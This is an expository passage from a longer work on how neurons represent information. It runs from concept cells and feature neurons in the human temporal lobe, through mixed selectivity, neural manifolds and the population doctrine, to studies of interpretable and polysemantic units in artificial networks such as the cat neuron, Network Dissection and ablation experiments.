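Arruda and Quian Quiroga think that many of these responses are false positives, because each photograph appeared only once and the criterion was weak. They describe the criterion as two standard deviations above baseline, but Cao and colleagues required a person's photographs to produce a response two standard deviations above the cell's average for all 50 people. The cell also had to pass a statistical test for differences between people. The objection still has force, because 5 per cent of cells, or 79 of the 1,577, would pass that test by chance, and with 50 people, one will often exceed the other threshold by luck. As many as half of the 155 selective cells could therefore be false positives, although chance can't explain all of them.

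Showing each photograph only once matters less for measuring a response to a person, who appeared in ten photographs, than for measuring a response to a region of the map, whose boundary depends on individual photographs. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also find the regions arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside. This may be partly because the map reduces many facial features to two dimensions. Cao and colleagues obtained similar results when they used all the network's features, and when they replaced the network with others trained on faces. Networks trained to recognise objects yielded fewer feature neurons. The group's follow-up, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, built the map from recordings in the visual part of the human temporal lobe and again reported cells tuned to regions of it. This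 partly answers the worry that the regions are a product of one artificial network.

The feature neurons among the cells for several people responded after 264 milliseconds, and cells that followed conceptual associations responded after 387, as one would expect if the brain processes appearance first. This order isn't decisive, because 264 milliseconds is only slightly earlier than the roughly 300 at which the cells in the 2005 study began to respond. The critics argue that a response after 438 milliseconds is too late for visual perception and more likely reflects memory, but that figure is for the cells that responded to a single person, not the feature neurons.

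The hardest objection to answer is that people who look alike are often related in other ways. Five of the patients rated every pair of celebrities for how similar they looked and how closely they were connected, and the two ratings correlated at about 0.4. Cao and colleagues tried to separate visual similarity from conceptual association in cells that responded to several people. Sixteen cells followed only visual similarity, six followed only conceptual association, 19 followed neither, and 21 followed both and so could fit either explanation.

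Strangers' faces make a cleaner test because a patient knows nothing that could connect them. Ten of the patients also saw photographs of 144 people they had never met. For 26 feature neurons, some of these faces fell inside the region that the celebrities' faces had defined, and they excited the cells more than the other strangers' faces did. This result is hard to explain if the cells respond only to concepts, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga do not discuss it. But the effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it comes from 26 of the 146 feature neurons that the researchers could check.

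Visual similarity can't explain why a cell responds to a written name, as the Halle Berry unit and the 86 concept cells in the sleep study did. Cao and colleagues accept that such cells exist, and suggest that feature neurons are an intermediate step that takes in visual information and helps build the more abstract responses. So the disagreement is mainly about how many of the cells that respond to several faces do so because those faces look alike.

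To test both explanations on the same cell, researchers could find one that responds to a group of similar-looking strangers, then teach the patient that one of the strangers is married to someone who looks completely different. If the cell responds to appearance, it should keep responding to the whole group but not to the spouse. If it responds to associations, as the cells in Ison's experiment seemed to, it should start responding to the spouse.

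## Mixed selectivity, neural manifolds and the population doctrine

Researchers can usually name what a concept cell responds to. This is harder for most cells in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain that helps monkeys and people follow rules and hold things in mind. One of these cells may respond to a picture only when it follows a particular first picture, and do so in one task but not in another. Physiologists recorded many such cells but seldom analysed them. In the 2010s several groups found that these cells were easier to understand together than one at a time, and some neuroscientists concluded that the unit of explanation should be the population rather than the neuron.

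Better equipment, such as arrays of about a hundred electrodes and microscopes that pick up light from active cells, let researchers record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, explain that such recordings give an estimate of the population's state on a single trial. In 2010, for example, Marlene Cohen and John Maunsell used groups of cells in monkeys' visual cortex to estimate attention trial by trial, and the estimate predicted how accurately and quickly the monkeys detected a subtle change.

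Yet for several of the best-known population results, researchers recorded one or a few cells at a time, repeated the same conditions with each, and combined the data as if they had recorded all the cells at once. This method loses the moment-to-moment fluctuations that neurons share, but it still shows how their average responses relate to one another.

### Cells that mix several things

In 2013, Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember them in order. The first came from a set of four and the second from the remaining three. In the recognition task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, three objects appeared together and the monkey looked at the two it had seen, in their original order.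 The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

Many neurons showed mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to a combination of these variables. One neuron fired mostly when the second object was A or D, but only in the recall task and only after object C. A computer program could decode the task and each object from the activity of the whole population with close to 100 per cent accuracy.

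The researchers then asked whether this information came only from neurons that were selective for one variable in the usual sense. A neuron counts as selective for the task if its average response differs between the two tasks. Suppose one neuron fires at 20 spikes per second for object A in recall and object B in recognition, and at 10 in the other two cases. A second neuron fires at 20 for A and 10 for B, whatever the task. Each averages 15 in both tasks, so neither counts as selective for the task. But their combined responses identify it. If both fire at 20, for example, the object is A and the task is recall.

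Rigotti and his colleagues looked for such information by adding noise to each neuron's responses until the neuron's average response was the same for both tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. The program could still decode the task. Its accuracy began at chance, rose as the monkey had more objects to remember, and was higher with more neurons. The same thing happened when they removed selectivity for the first or second object. So the population carried information about each variable that a survey of single-cell averages would have missed. Like most decoding results, this does not show that the brain extracts the information in the same way.

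### What nonlinear mixing adds

Mixing can also make information easier for a later neuron to use. For example, it can let a single readout neuron detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, a condition called exclusive or. In the invented example below, the readout neuron should fire only for object B in the recognition task and object A in the recall task.

| Situation | Object cell | Task cell | Linear mixed cell | Nonlinear mixed cell | Readout |
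|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, recognition | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A, recall | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| B, recall | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The linear mixed cell responds to both variables, but its rate is half the sum of the other two, so it doesn't help. For each of the first three cells, the rates in the top and bottom rows add up to the same total as the rates in the two middle rows. The same is therefore true of any weighted sum of these cells. No choice of weights can put both middle rows above the threshold and both outer rows below it, because the middle total would then be larger.

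The nonlinear cell fires only for the combination of B and recall, which breaks this equality. The readout can now add the responses of the object and task cells and subtract twice the response of the nonlinear cell. This gives 0, 10, 10 and 0, so a threshold of 5 separates the 10s from the 0s.

In activation space, the first three cells place the four situations on a flat surface, where no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. The nonlinear cell adds a dimension by lifting one corner off the surface. A linear readout can then produce all 16 (2⁴) ways of dividing the four situations into "fire" and "don't fire", compared with 14 before.

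Rigotti and his colleagues used this relation in reverse, counting how many of the possible divisions of the 24 conditions a linear readout could learn and taking the base-2 logarithm as the dimensionality. While the monkeys remembered both objects, the estimate reached its maximum of 24, meaning that the readout could learn all 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, divisions. Simulated neurons that each responded to a single variable gave fewer than eight dimensions, or fewer than 256 divisions. To estimate the dimensionality of populations larger than 237 neurons, the researchers made extra neurons by swapping the object labels on real ones, which assumes that unrecorded neurons behave like the recorded ones.

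A local code with a separate cell for each of the 24 conditions would also reach the maximum. The researchers ruled out such a code because the activity was fairly dense and the most selective cells contributed little to the result.

When monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, although the program could still decode both objects. The nonlinear part of the responses accounted for the fall. This suggests that the monkeys still remembered the objects but couldn't combine the information properly. Ebitz and Hayden caution that noisier responses can also make a readout fail, and that some errors occur when an animal is exploring, which increases noise. Rigotti's group had checked that changes in single-cell variability did not explain the effect, but they only observed the errors. To show that nonlinear mixing is necessary, an experimenter would have to disrupt it and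 leave the rest of the activity intact.

Researchers also disagree about how common such mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports limited amounts in the prefrontal cortex and even less in the posterior parietal cortex, another area involved in cognitive tasks. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes a continuous range of mixtures, with weights that vary from cell to cell, rather than separate classes of neuron. In the example above, one nonlinear cell was enough because the cells were perfectly reliable. If real cells are noisy and only slightly nonlinear, a readout needs many of them.

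### Face cells and their axes

Individual cells with mixed selectivity can still follow a simple rule. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported such a rule for cells in the face patches, which are small areas of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex where most cells prefer faces.

They began with 200 photographs of faces and marked 58 points on each, such as the corners of the eyes. The positions of these points described the face's shape. They then warped every photograph so that its points matched the average positions, and the warped photograph described the face's appearance, such as its skin texture. Principal component analysis reduced each description to 25 numbers. Each face was therefore a point in a 50-dimensional space, and the researchers could generate a realistic face from any point. They showed 2,000 of these generated faces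 to two monkeys while recording from 205 cells, one at a time.

The rule is that a cell's response r rises in proportion to the face's position along one axis. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, a later paper on the same code, writes it as

r = c · f + c₀

Here f is the list of the face's features, c is the list of the cell's weights, and c₀ is a constant. With only two features, a cell might fire at 20 + 3f₁ + 4f₂ spikes per second. The face (1, 1) then produces 27 spikes per second. Adding (4, −3), a change at right angles to the cell's axis (3, 4), gives the face (5, −2). This face looks different but also produces 27, because 3 × 4 and 4 × −3 cancel.

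A cell that stands for one person should instead respond most strongly to that person's face, and its response should fall as faces become less similar in any direction. Page's localist units worked this way, and his simulation had shown that they could not be told apart from a distributed code by counting distinguishable faces. Chang and Tsao found a better test, which was to examine how a cell's response changes at right angles to the axis. The response should peak there if the cell stands for a person, and stay flat if the cell measures position along the axis.

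For a stricter test, Chang and Tsao worked out a cell's axis while they were still recording from it, then created faces that varied along the axis and at right angles to it. The cell's response changed strongly along the axis but hardly at all between faces that differed greatly at right angles to it. For faces left out of the fitting, the axis account explained about 57 per cent of the variation in responses and the preferred-face account about 42 per cent. Random variation between trials limited any prediction to about 71 per cent.

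The rule also explains why a very selective cell may respond to several people who look nothing alike. If a cell fires only for faces far along its axis, those faces can still differ in dozens of other ways. No single cell identifies a face, but using all 205 cells, Chang and Tsao could pick out the face a monkey had seen from among 40 about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by guessing. This result fits Barlow's preference for describing individual cells better than it fits his fourth dogma, because each cell can be described precisely, but as measuring a face's position along an axis rather than as having something like the meaning of a word.

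In a commentary, Rossion and Taubert (2017) disputed press reports that the experiment had cracked the code for recognising individual faces. They pointed out that researchers had proposed population codes for faces decades earlier, and called the grandmother cell a straw man. They are right about the history, but the test with specially made faces was new. Its limitation is that all the faces were unfamiliar, while Bowers claims dedicated cells only for familiar people. The result is strong evidence against cells tuned to particular strangers, but there was little reason to expect such cells.

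Later experiments also complicate the rule. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* describes an experiment in which researchers swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between pictures of monkeys. The cells responded mainly to individual parts and hardly at all to particular combinations. A weighted sum would also be insensitive to combinations, so the result counts less against the idea of an axis than against Chang and Tsao's choice of dimensions. Most of those dimensions changed several parts of the face together.

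*Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* reports that a cell's axis for faces at first matched its axis for other objects, which is useful for detecting that something is a face. About 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the axis for faces changed. The meaning of a cell's firing may therefore depend on when it is measured, even within a single glance.

### From state space to manifold

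A neural manifold is the part of activation space that a population's activity occupies. A recording of a hundred neurons gives points in a hundred-dimensional space. Researchers can't draw that space, so they look for a few directions that capture most of the variation.

Principal component analysis finds these directions in order. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and each later component is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Suppose two neurons each have a variance of 100, and their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together, is 80. The variance is 180 along the direction in which both increase equally, and 20 along the direction at right angles to it, in which one rises as the other falls. The first component accounts for 180 of the total variance of 200, or 90 per cent, so a single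 number at each moment describes the pair's activity fairly well.

Joining the points in time order gives a trajectory, the path of the population's state during a trial. If many trajectories stay on the same line, curve or sheet, that shape is the manifold. According to Ebitz and Hayden, the word can mean either all the states a network could ever produce or only those that researchers observed in some of its neurons during a particular task. An observed manifold may therefore change with the task.

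Head-direction cells in rodents give a clear example of a curved manifold. Each cell fires most when the head points in a particular direction. As the animal turns through a full circle, different cells become active one after another until the population returns to its starting state, so its activity traces a closed ring. The angle alone specifies a position on the ring, but the ring needs at least two dimensions. If every cell has a broad, cosine-shaped tuning curve, the ring lies in a flat plane. With narrower curves, it bends through many dimensions, and principal component analysis may give ten dimensions for what is still a single variable. Researchers have since found similar curves in language models.

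In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues found such a ring in recordings from mice, using an analysis that had no information about which way the animals were facing. The ring persisted during dream sleep, when the head was still. The animals' movements could not have produced it then, so the structure must come partly from connections in the brain.

### Rotations during a reach

Georgopoulos and his colleagues found cells in motor cortex with preferred directions, which made the area seem well suited to single-cell descriptions. Those descriptions worked less well over time, because a cell's preferred direction often reversed during a reach, and its preferences while the monkey prepared to move were almost unrelated to its preferences during the movement.

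Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, compared two explanations. On the older view, a neuron's rate is a function of features of the movement, such as the hand's speed or direction. On the other, the population is a dynamical system, whose present state helps determine its next one:

dr/dt = f(r) + u

Here r is the list of all the neurons' rates, dr/dt is how fast they are changing, f is a rule set by the connections, and u is input from elsewhere. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), researchers had proposed this view of motor cortex by 1992 but found it hard to test without recordings from populations. But seven of the nine data sets that Churchland and his colleagues used came from single electrodes. They needed many neurons recorded under the same conditions more than they needed simultaneous recordings.

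Four monkeys made between 27 and 108 kinds of reach, some straight and some curved around barriers. The researchers reduced the average responses to six principal components and then looked for the plane in which the state rotated most strongly. In a plane with coordinates x and y, pure rotation follows the rule

dx/dt = −ωy and dy/dt = ωx

where ω is the speed of rotation. Each coordinate drives the other, as a pendulum's position and velocity do.

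For about 200 milliseconds around the start of the movement, the state rotated in the same direction for every kind of reach, including reaches in opposite directions. The state during preparation determined where the rotation began. Individual cells looked erratic because each followed its own mixture of the plane's two coordinates. The plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, and two or three such planes together captured 50 to 70 per cent.

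An analysis designed to find rotation might find some in almost any data, so the researchers also applied it to shuffled recordings, to simulated neurons tuned to the hand's velocity, and to the electrical activity of the monkeys' muscles. None of these showed comparable rotations. Faster reaches also had wider rotations, not quicker ones, which is hard to explain if the cells simply describe the hand's movement. They also showed that adding a fast rotation to a slow one could closely reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, so a brain could use rotations to generate movements that aren't rhythmic.

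This makes the dynamical view plausible, but rotation is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Cells that become active one after another, in the same order for every reach, also make the population's state rotate, even if an outside signal triggers each of them. Other researchers found little or no rotation in the motor cortex of monkeys grasping objects. If motor cortex is a dynamical system, its dynamics differ between reaching and grasping.

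### Motion, colour and a line of states

In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), Mante, Sussillo and colleagues studied why the same sight can lead to one action now and another a moment later. Two monkeys watched a cloud of moving red and green dots. A cue indicated whether to report the main direction of motion or the main colour, which they did by looking at one of two targets. The motion and the colour could correspond to different targets.

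To test whether the brain blocks the irrelevant information before it reaches the prefrontal cortex, the researchers combined recordings from 388 single cells and 1,014 mixtures of neighbouring cells, most of them made on different days. They reduced the responses to 12 principal components and used regression to find four directions, one each for the monkey's choice, the motion, the colour and the current rule. Most cells responded to several of these variables, but the four directions separated the variables.

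While the dots were visible, the state moved gradually along the choice axis and also swung away from it, further when the motion or colour was stronger. Irrelevant evidence produced almost as large a swing as relevant evidence. Strong motion that the monkey was ignoring pushed the state further than moderate motion it was using. The irrelevant information therefore reached the prefrontal cortex, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice.

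The researchers trained an artificial network on a similar task, without telling it how to select the right information, and studied its solution. The network had a line of states at which its activity would stay if the input stopped. Its position along the line recorded the evidence so far. An input pushed the state off the line, and the network's connections then brought it back, but to a place that depended on the rule. Near the line, the net movement is

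(s · u) ρ

where u is the push from the input, ρ is the direction of the line, and s is a direction called the selection vector. Only s turns when the rule changes.

For example, we can write the push as (motion, colour), with positive numbers favouring the right-hand target. The dots give (3, −2) under either rule. If the rule is motion, s is (1, 0) and the state ends up 3 steps closer to "right". If the rule is colour, s is (0, 1) and the state ends up 2 steps closer to "left".

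Researchers looking at single cells would probably not have thought of this mechanism, because neither the line nor the selection vector belongs to any one cell. The evidence that monkeys use it is less direct. The network's trajectories resembled those from the prefrontal cortex, but the monkeys' activity returned towards the choice axis before the dots disappeared and the network's did not. In one of the two monkeys, the colour results were ambiguous and could fit early filtering. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) later reported that the prefrontal cortex uses several dimensions for the rule and for the decision, so one axis per variable is a simplification.

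### How many dimensions?

Churchland's and Mante's groups described the activity of large populations with a few dimensions, but their experiments would have made it hard to find many. If an experimenter averages the responses to each of eight reaching directions, the result at any moment is eight points, which span at most seven dimensions however many neurons there are. Simple tuning can reduce the number further. If every motor cell followed Georgopoulos's cosine rule exactly, the activity of a million cells would span only three dimensions, because a direction in space has three coordinates, and the manifold would add nothing to the tuning curves.

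Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and their colleagues used far more stimuli, showing mice 2,800 natural images while recording simultaneously from 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. They released the data in 2018 as *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex*. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* (2019), they reported that the variance of the nth principal component was proportional to 1/n. The second component therefore had half the variance of the first and the tenth had a tenth, and the decline continued without a clear end.

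With 1,000 components whose variance falls as 1/n, the first ten account for about 39 per cent of the variance and the first hundred for about 69 per cent. A plot of two or three components would therefore leave out most of the variance in the activity of the mouse's visual cortex. If the variance fell as 1/n² instead, the first ten would account for 94 per cent.

The 1/n rule still held after the researchers altered the images to remove their usual pattern of variation, so it did not come simply from the statistics of natural images. They proved that if the variance fell more slowly, very small changes in an image could dominate the response. Their theory also predicted a steeper fall for images that vary in fewer ways, and they confirmed this with simpler stimuli. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* warns that such measurements are difficult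 when responses are noisy and there are more neurons than trials. The exact rate of the fall is therefore less certain than the general point that a richer set of stimuli reveals more dimensions.

So a small number of dimensions in the laboratory may reflect the task more than the brain, but task design can't explain everything. Ebitz and Hayden note that irrelevant things, such as an image's location, also influence mice choosing between two images, so behaviour can have more dimensions than the task. Some manifolds also reflect real limits on what a network can do. In 2014, Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys control a cursor with their neural activity, then changed which patterns moved it. The monkeys learned more easily when the new patterns lay on the existing manifold than when they lay outside it. This is better evidence of a limit than a plot of recorded activity, because the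 researchers tested whether the monkeys could produce patterns outside the manifold.

### The population doctrine

Several neuroscientists drew general claims of varying strength from these results. Rafael Yuste argued in 2015 that groups of neurons can form physiological units, with states and properties that no single cell has. In 2019, Shreya Saxena and John Cunningham, who had worked on the reaching experiments, described the population as the essential unit of computation in many brain regions. Ebitz and Hayden define the population doctrine as the belief that the population is the fundamental unit of computation, but don't think accepting it requires anyone to stop studying single cells.

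They also say the idea "is not new". In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that groups of connected cells, which he called assemblies, keep activity going in ways no isolated cell could, and the population vector dates from the 1980s. They see the novelty in a shared set of concepts and tools, including state spaces, manifolds and dynamics.

A population analysis can reveal things that a survey of single cells would miss. Suppose neuron A fires at 20 or 30 spikes per second depending on the picture, but its rate also drifts up and down. Neuron B's rate drifts in the same way but doesn't depend on the picture. A physiologist would call B untuned and discard it, yet subtracting B's rate from A's removes the drift and makes the picture easier to decode. In 2017, Matthew Leavitt and colleagues found that untuned neurons contribute to population codes. Only simultaneous recording can show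 this benefit, because it depends on A and B drifting together.

In the inferior temporal cortex, the direction of the population's state indicates which object a monkey is looking at. Andrew Jaegle and colleagues reported in 2019 that the state's distance from zero predicts how well the monkey will remember the object. This distance reflects the total activity of all the neurons, whichever objects each one responds to most. Ebitz and Hayden admit that this analysis may seem obvious in hindsight, but they doubt that someone studying one neuron at a time would have tried it.

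These examples show that population analysis is useful. The claim that the population is *fundamental* is harder to support, partly because it is unclear what counts as a population. A neuron is bounded by its membrane, but a population usually consists of whichever cells the electrodes happened to reach. Mante and colleagues pooled cells from all their recording sites because all the sites seemed to contribute. Churchland and colleagues pooled cells from two neighbouring motor areas, whose properties differ on average but overlap. They left open whether the rotations arise in those areas or in loops that run through the spinal cord and deeper parts of the brain.

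The boundary determines what counts as the system's own dynamics and what counts as input. In the equation for dr/dt, moving a group of cells outside the population moves their influence from f to u. A rotation that looks self-generated in a large population may therefore look externally driven in a smaller one. Researchers could instead draw the boundary by function, for example around all the cells that affect a particular muscle or a later brain area. They would then need to know the wiring, which they would have to learn largely by studying how individual cells connect.

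### Can a manifold hide the algorithm?

Many different sets of tuned cells can produce the same geometry, as the two schemes for redness and roundness did. Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* that a manifold can therefore hide how a brain solves a problem. Their example compares place cells in the hippocampus, which each fire at one spot in a room, with grid cells, which each fire at many spots arranged in a regular triangular pattern.

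Principal component analysis produces very similar plots for place cells and grid cells recorded while a rat explores a room. Yet the two types of cell probably do different jobs. Whittington and Dorrell associate place cells with memory, and grid cells with a general map of space that the animal can reuse elsewhere. Theorists proposed different circuits for the two because their firing patterns differ.

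They concede that the example is "slightly a straw man", because other population analyses would tell the two kinds of cell apart. For instance, when an animal moves to a different room, place cells change their preferred spots in unrelated ways, while neighbouring grid cells tend to shift together. The example is a good objection to relying on a single plot, but not to studying populations.

They argue that single cells are informative because brains work under particular constraints. Firing rates can't be negative, and spikes use energy. In theory, these constraints can make it most energy-efficient for each neuron to respond to one variable, provided the variables are sufficiently independent. A cell's tuning may then match a part of the procedure the brain is carrying out.

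Whittington and Dorrell illustrate this with an artificial network that solves a version of the exclusive-or problem. Besides the usual two inputs, the network receives a third that indicates the answer, separating the two classes by a gap of size Δ. If Δ is large, the network uses the third input and needs only two neurons. If Δ is small, it doesn't use the third input and has a separate neuron for each of the four combinations of the other two. Both networks give the right answers, but looking at their neurons shows which method each one uses.

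But the activity of the two networks probably differs in shape too, with the four cases forming two clusters in one network and spreading out in four directions in the other. So the example shows that single neurons can make an algorithm easy to recognise, but it doesn't show that a population analysis would miss it. Whittington and Dorrell claim no more than this. They describe single-cell tuning as a useful extra constraint and say that their broader theory is far from established, especially for vision, where researchers often don't know what task the brain is solving.

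A more serious case comes from the experiment with coloured dots. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to prefrontal responses and found two that fit equally well. In one, the rule changes how the prefrontal cells interact, as in the trained network, while in the other it leaves those interactions the same and slightly changes the signals that reach the cells. The original researchers had looked for such signal changes in one monkey, in a visual area that responds to motion, and found no consistent effect, but small changes would be easy to miss. To tell the two apart, experimenters could measure the signals as they arrive, or push the prefrontal activity in a known direction under each rule and see where it settles.

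## Interpretable and polysemantic neurons in artificial networks, 2012–2021

Researchers can record and alter every unit in an artificial network, but between 2012 and 2018 they still disagreed about whether single units mean anything. They reported that single units could detect faces and cats, that single units were no more meaningful than random directions, that they were much more meaningful than random directions, and that removing the most selective ones made little difference. Much of the disagreement arose because researchers were measuring different things.

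### The cat neuron

Le, Ranzato and colleagues tried to train a face detector on unlabelled images in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012). They took inspiration from the "grandmother neuron" and cited the recordings of concept cells in epilepsy patients. Their network had a billion adjustable connections and trained for three days on a thousand computers, using 10 million frames, each from a different YouTube video.

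The method extended Olshausen and Field's sparse coding by applying the penalty on activity to groups of units. A group counted as active if any of its members was, so grouping units that detected similar things lowered the penalty. The researchers called the layer of units "simple" and the layer of groups "complex", after Hubel and Wiesel's cells, and stacked three of these pairs.

They then tested every neuron on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from other things. The best neuron classified 81.7 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "not a face". Picking the best of many neurons inflates its score, but probably not by much, since the best neuron in an untrained copy of the network reached only 67 per cent. When they removed pictures with faces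 from the training set, the best score fell to 72.5 per cent.

The cat neuron became the famous one, although it was right only about 75 per cent of the time, on a test where always answering "not a cat" would again have scored about 65. Neither neuron was much like a grandmother cell, since each responded to a broad category and made many mistakes. Le and colleagues also didn't check whether individual neurons were the right thing to study. A random mixture of neurons from the same layer might have detected faces just as well.

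### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single units with random mixtures. Researchers usually interpreted a unit by collecting the images that excited it most and looking for what they had in common. If a(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, this means finding the images with the largest value of

a(x) · e

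where e is a list with a 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for all the others. The researchers replaced e with a list of random numbers, which gives a random direction in activation space, and again collected the top images.

They did this with a network trained on handwritten digits and with AlexNet, which recognises objects in photographs. The top digits for one unit shared a rounded lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The random directions looked as meaningful as the units, so the researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

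The evidence for this was thin. The researchers judged the images by eye and looked only at the few that produced the highest values, and they acknowledged that such images don't explain how a unit responds to the rest. The top images for any direction might also look alike because similar images produce similar activations. Handwritten 2s, for example, form a cluster in activation space, and whichever cluster reaches furthest along a random direction will supply most of its top images. If the 2s reach furthest, a viewer will see a row of 2s and find the direction meaningful, even if the lower-ranked images show a mix of digits.

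### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the viewer's judgement with a score. They assembled images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and object parts. Most labels marked the exact pixels where the concept appeared.

The units they tested apply the same weights at every position in an image, so each produces a map of activations. The researchers highlighted the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with the labelled area for each concept:

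score = area in both ÷ area in either

A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04, a lenient threshold. If a unit's highlighted areas cover 10,000 pixels, lamps cover 15,000, and the two overlap in 1,000, the score is 1,000/24,000, or 0.042. The unit counts as a lamp detector although 90 per cent of what it highlights is something else. Bau and colleagues reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. They also had people check the labels for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units. For those 194, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of the labels that other people had written.

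The researchers then rotated the axes of this layer, replacing its 256 activations with 256 weighted combinations of them, each a direction at right angles to the others. This is like moving redness and roundness from the axes to the diagonals. The rotation loses no information, and a later layer could undo it exactly, so the network would classify every picture as before. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and by less after partial rotations. It should have stayed about the same if random directions were as meaningful as units.

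The axes of this layer therefore match nameable concepts better than other directions do. A likely reason is that the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives it a privileged basis, a set of axes that its architecture makes special.

Szegedy's group could easily have missed this, because a direction's ten highest-ranked images can look similar even when the direction matches no concept across thousands of pictures. But the new score misses directions that follow a pattern nobody has named. Like a tuning curve, it also describes what a unit responds to without showing whether the network uses it.

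### Removing units

To find out, researchers can set a unit's output to zero and see what the network gets wrong, a procedure called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, combined it with an index adapted from neuroscience. Ari Morcos had earlier studied population activity in the cortex. The index is

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

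where m₁ is the unit's average activity for the class of images that excites it most, and m₂ is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 8 for ships and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1.

Removing units from a network tests whether the selective ones matter most to its performance. In a network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the damage done by removing it, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network that sorted small pictures into ten classes, the correlation was −0.43, so removing the more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that relation came from the early layers, and in later layers there was none.

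Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. Losing units damaged these networks more than it damaged networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled images, those that did best on new images were also more robust to losing units. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units might be misleading, and noted that their result fitted the prefrontal recordings by Rigotti's and Mante's groups, in which populations of unselective cells carried the information.

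However, they measured selectivity for classes, not features, as they pointed out. A unit that fires only for wheels would have a low class selectivity index, because cars, bicycles and ambulances all have wheels. Many of the detectors that Network Dissection found could be of this kind.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun, Bau and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet that sorted pictures into 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by only 0.06 points, so a large loss in one class can barely change the overall figure.

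Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on pictures of waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, and the largest drop tended to be greater for units that were more selective for a class. Some loss in the worst of 365 classes is likely by chance alone, but chance doesn't explain why removing a unit that responded to beds would lower accuracy on bedrooms and hostels.

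Morcos and colleagues had shown that class-selective units matter no more than others to average accuracy. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity for a class is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but they also showed that selective units matter a good deal to accuracy on a few classes.

Even for those classes, no unit was indispensable. When the researchers removed the ten units that contributed most to a class, its accuracy fell by a little over 40 points on average, while removing random units had little effect. Thomas and French thought a grandmother cell in the brain would most likely play a similar role, as one contributor among many. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports the effects of removing single units from another network. Some units mattered to most classes, some to a few and some to none, partly because several units represented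 the same feature.

### Features, curves and a neuron for cats and cars

Elhage and colleagues recall that by 2020 the sceptics had been influential enough to prompt several papers describing a few neurons in extreme detail. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the best known of these efforts in *Zoom In*, where they proposed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activation space, which is often but not always a single neuron. They called the claim speculative, as Barlow had called his dogmas, and compared it with Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory, one part of which turned out to be badly wrong.

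Their strongest case was the curve detectors in InceptionV1, another network trained to recognise objects. Each detector fires for curves at a particular angle, and together they cover every angle. The researchers tested them with photographs, with drawn curves of varying angle and bend, and with images a program had adjusted to excite them as much as possible. Several of these methods came from the study of vision, and the researchers thanked the neuroscientist Brian Wandell for criticising their failure to use tuning curves.

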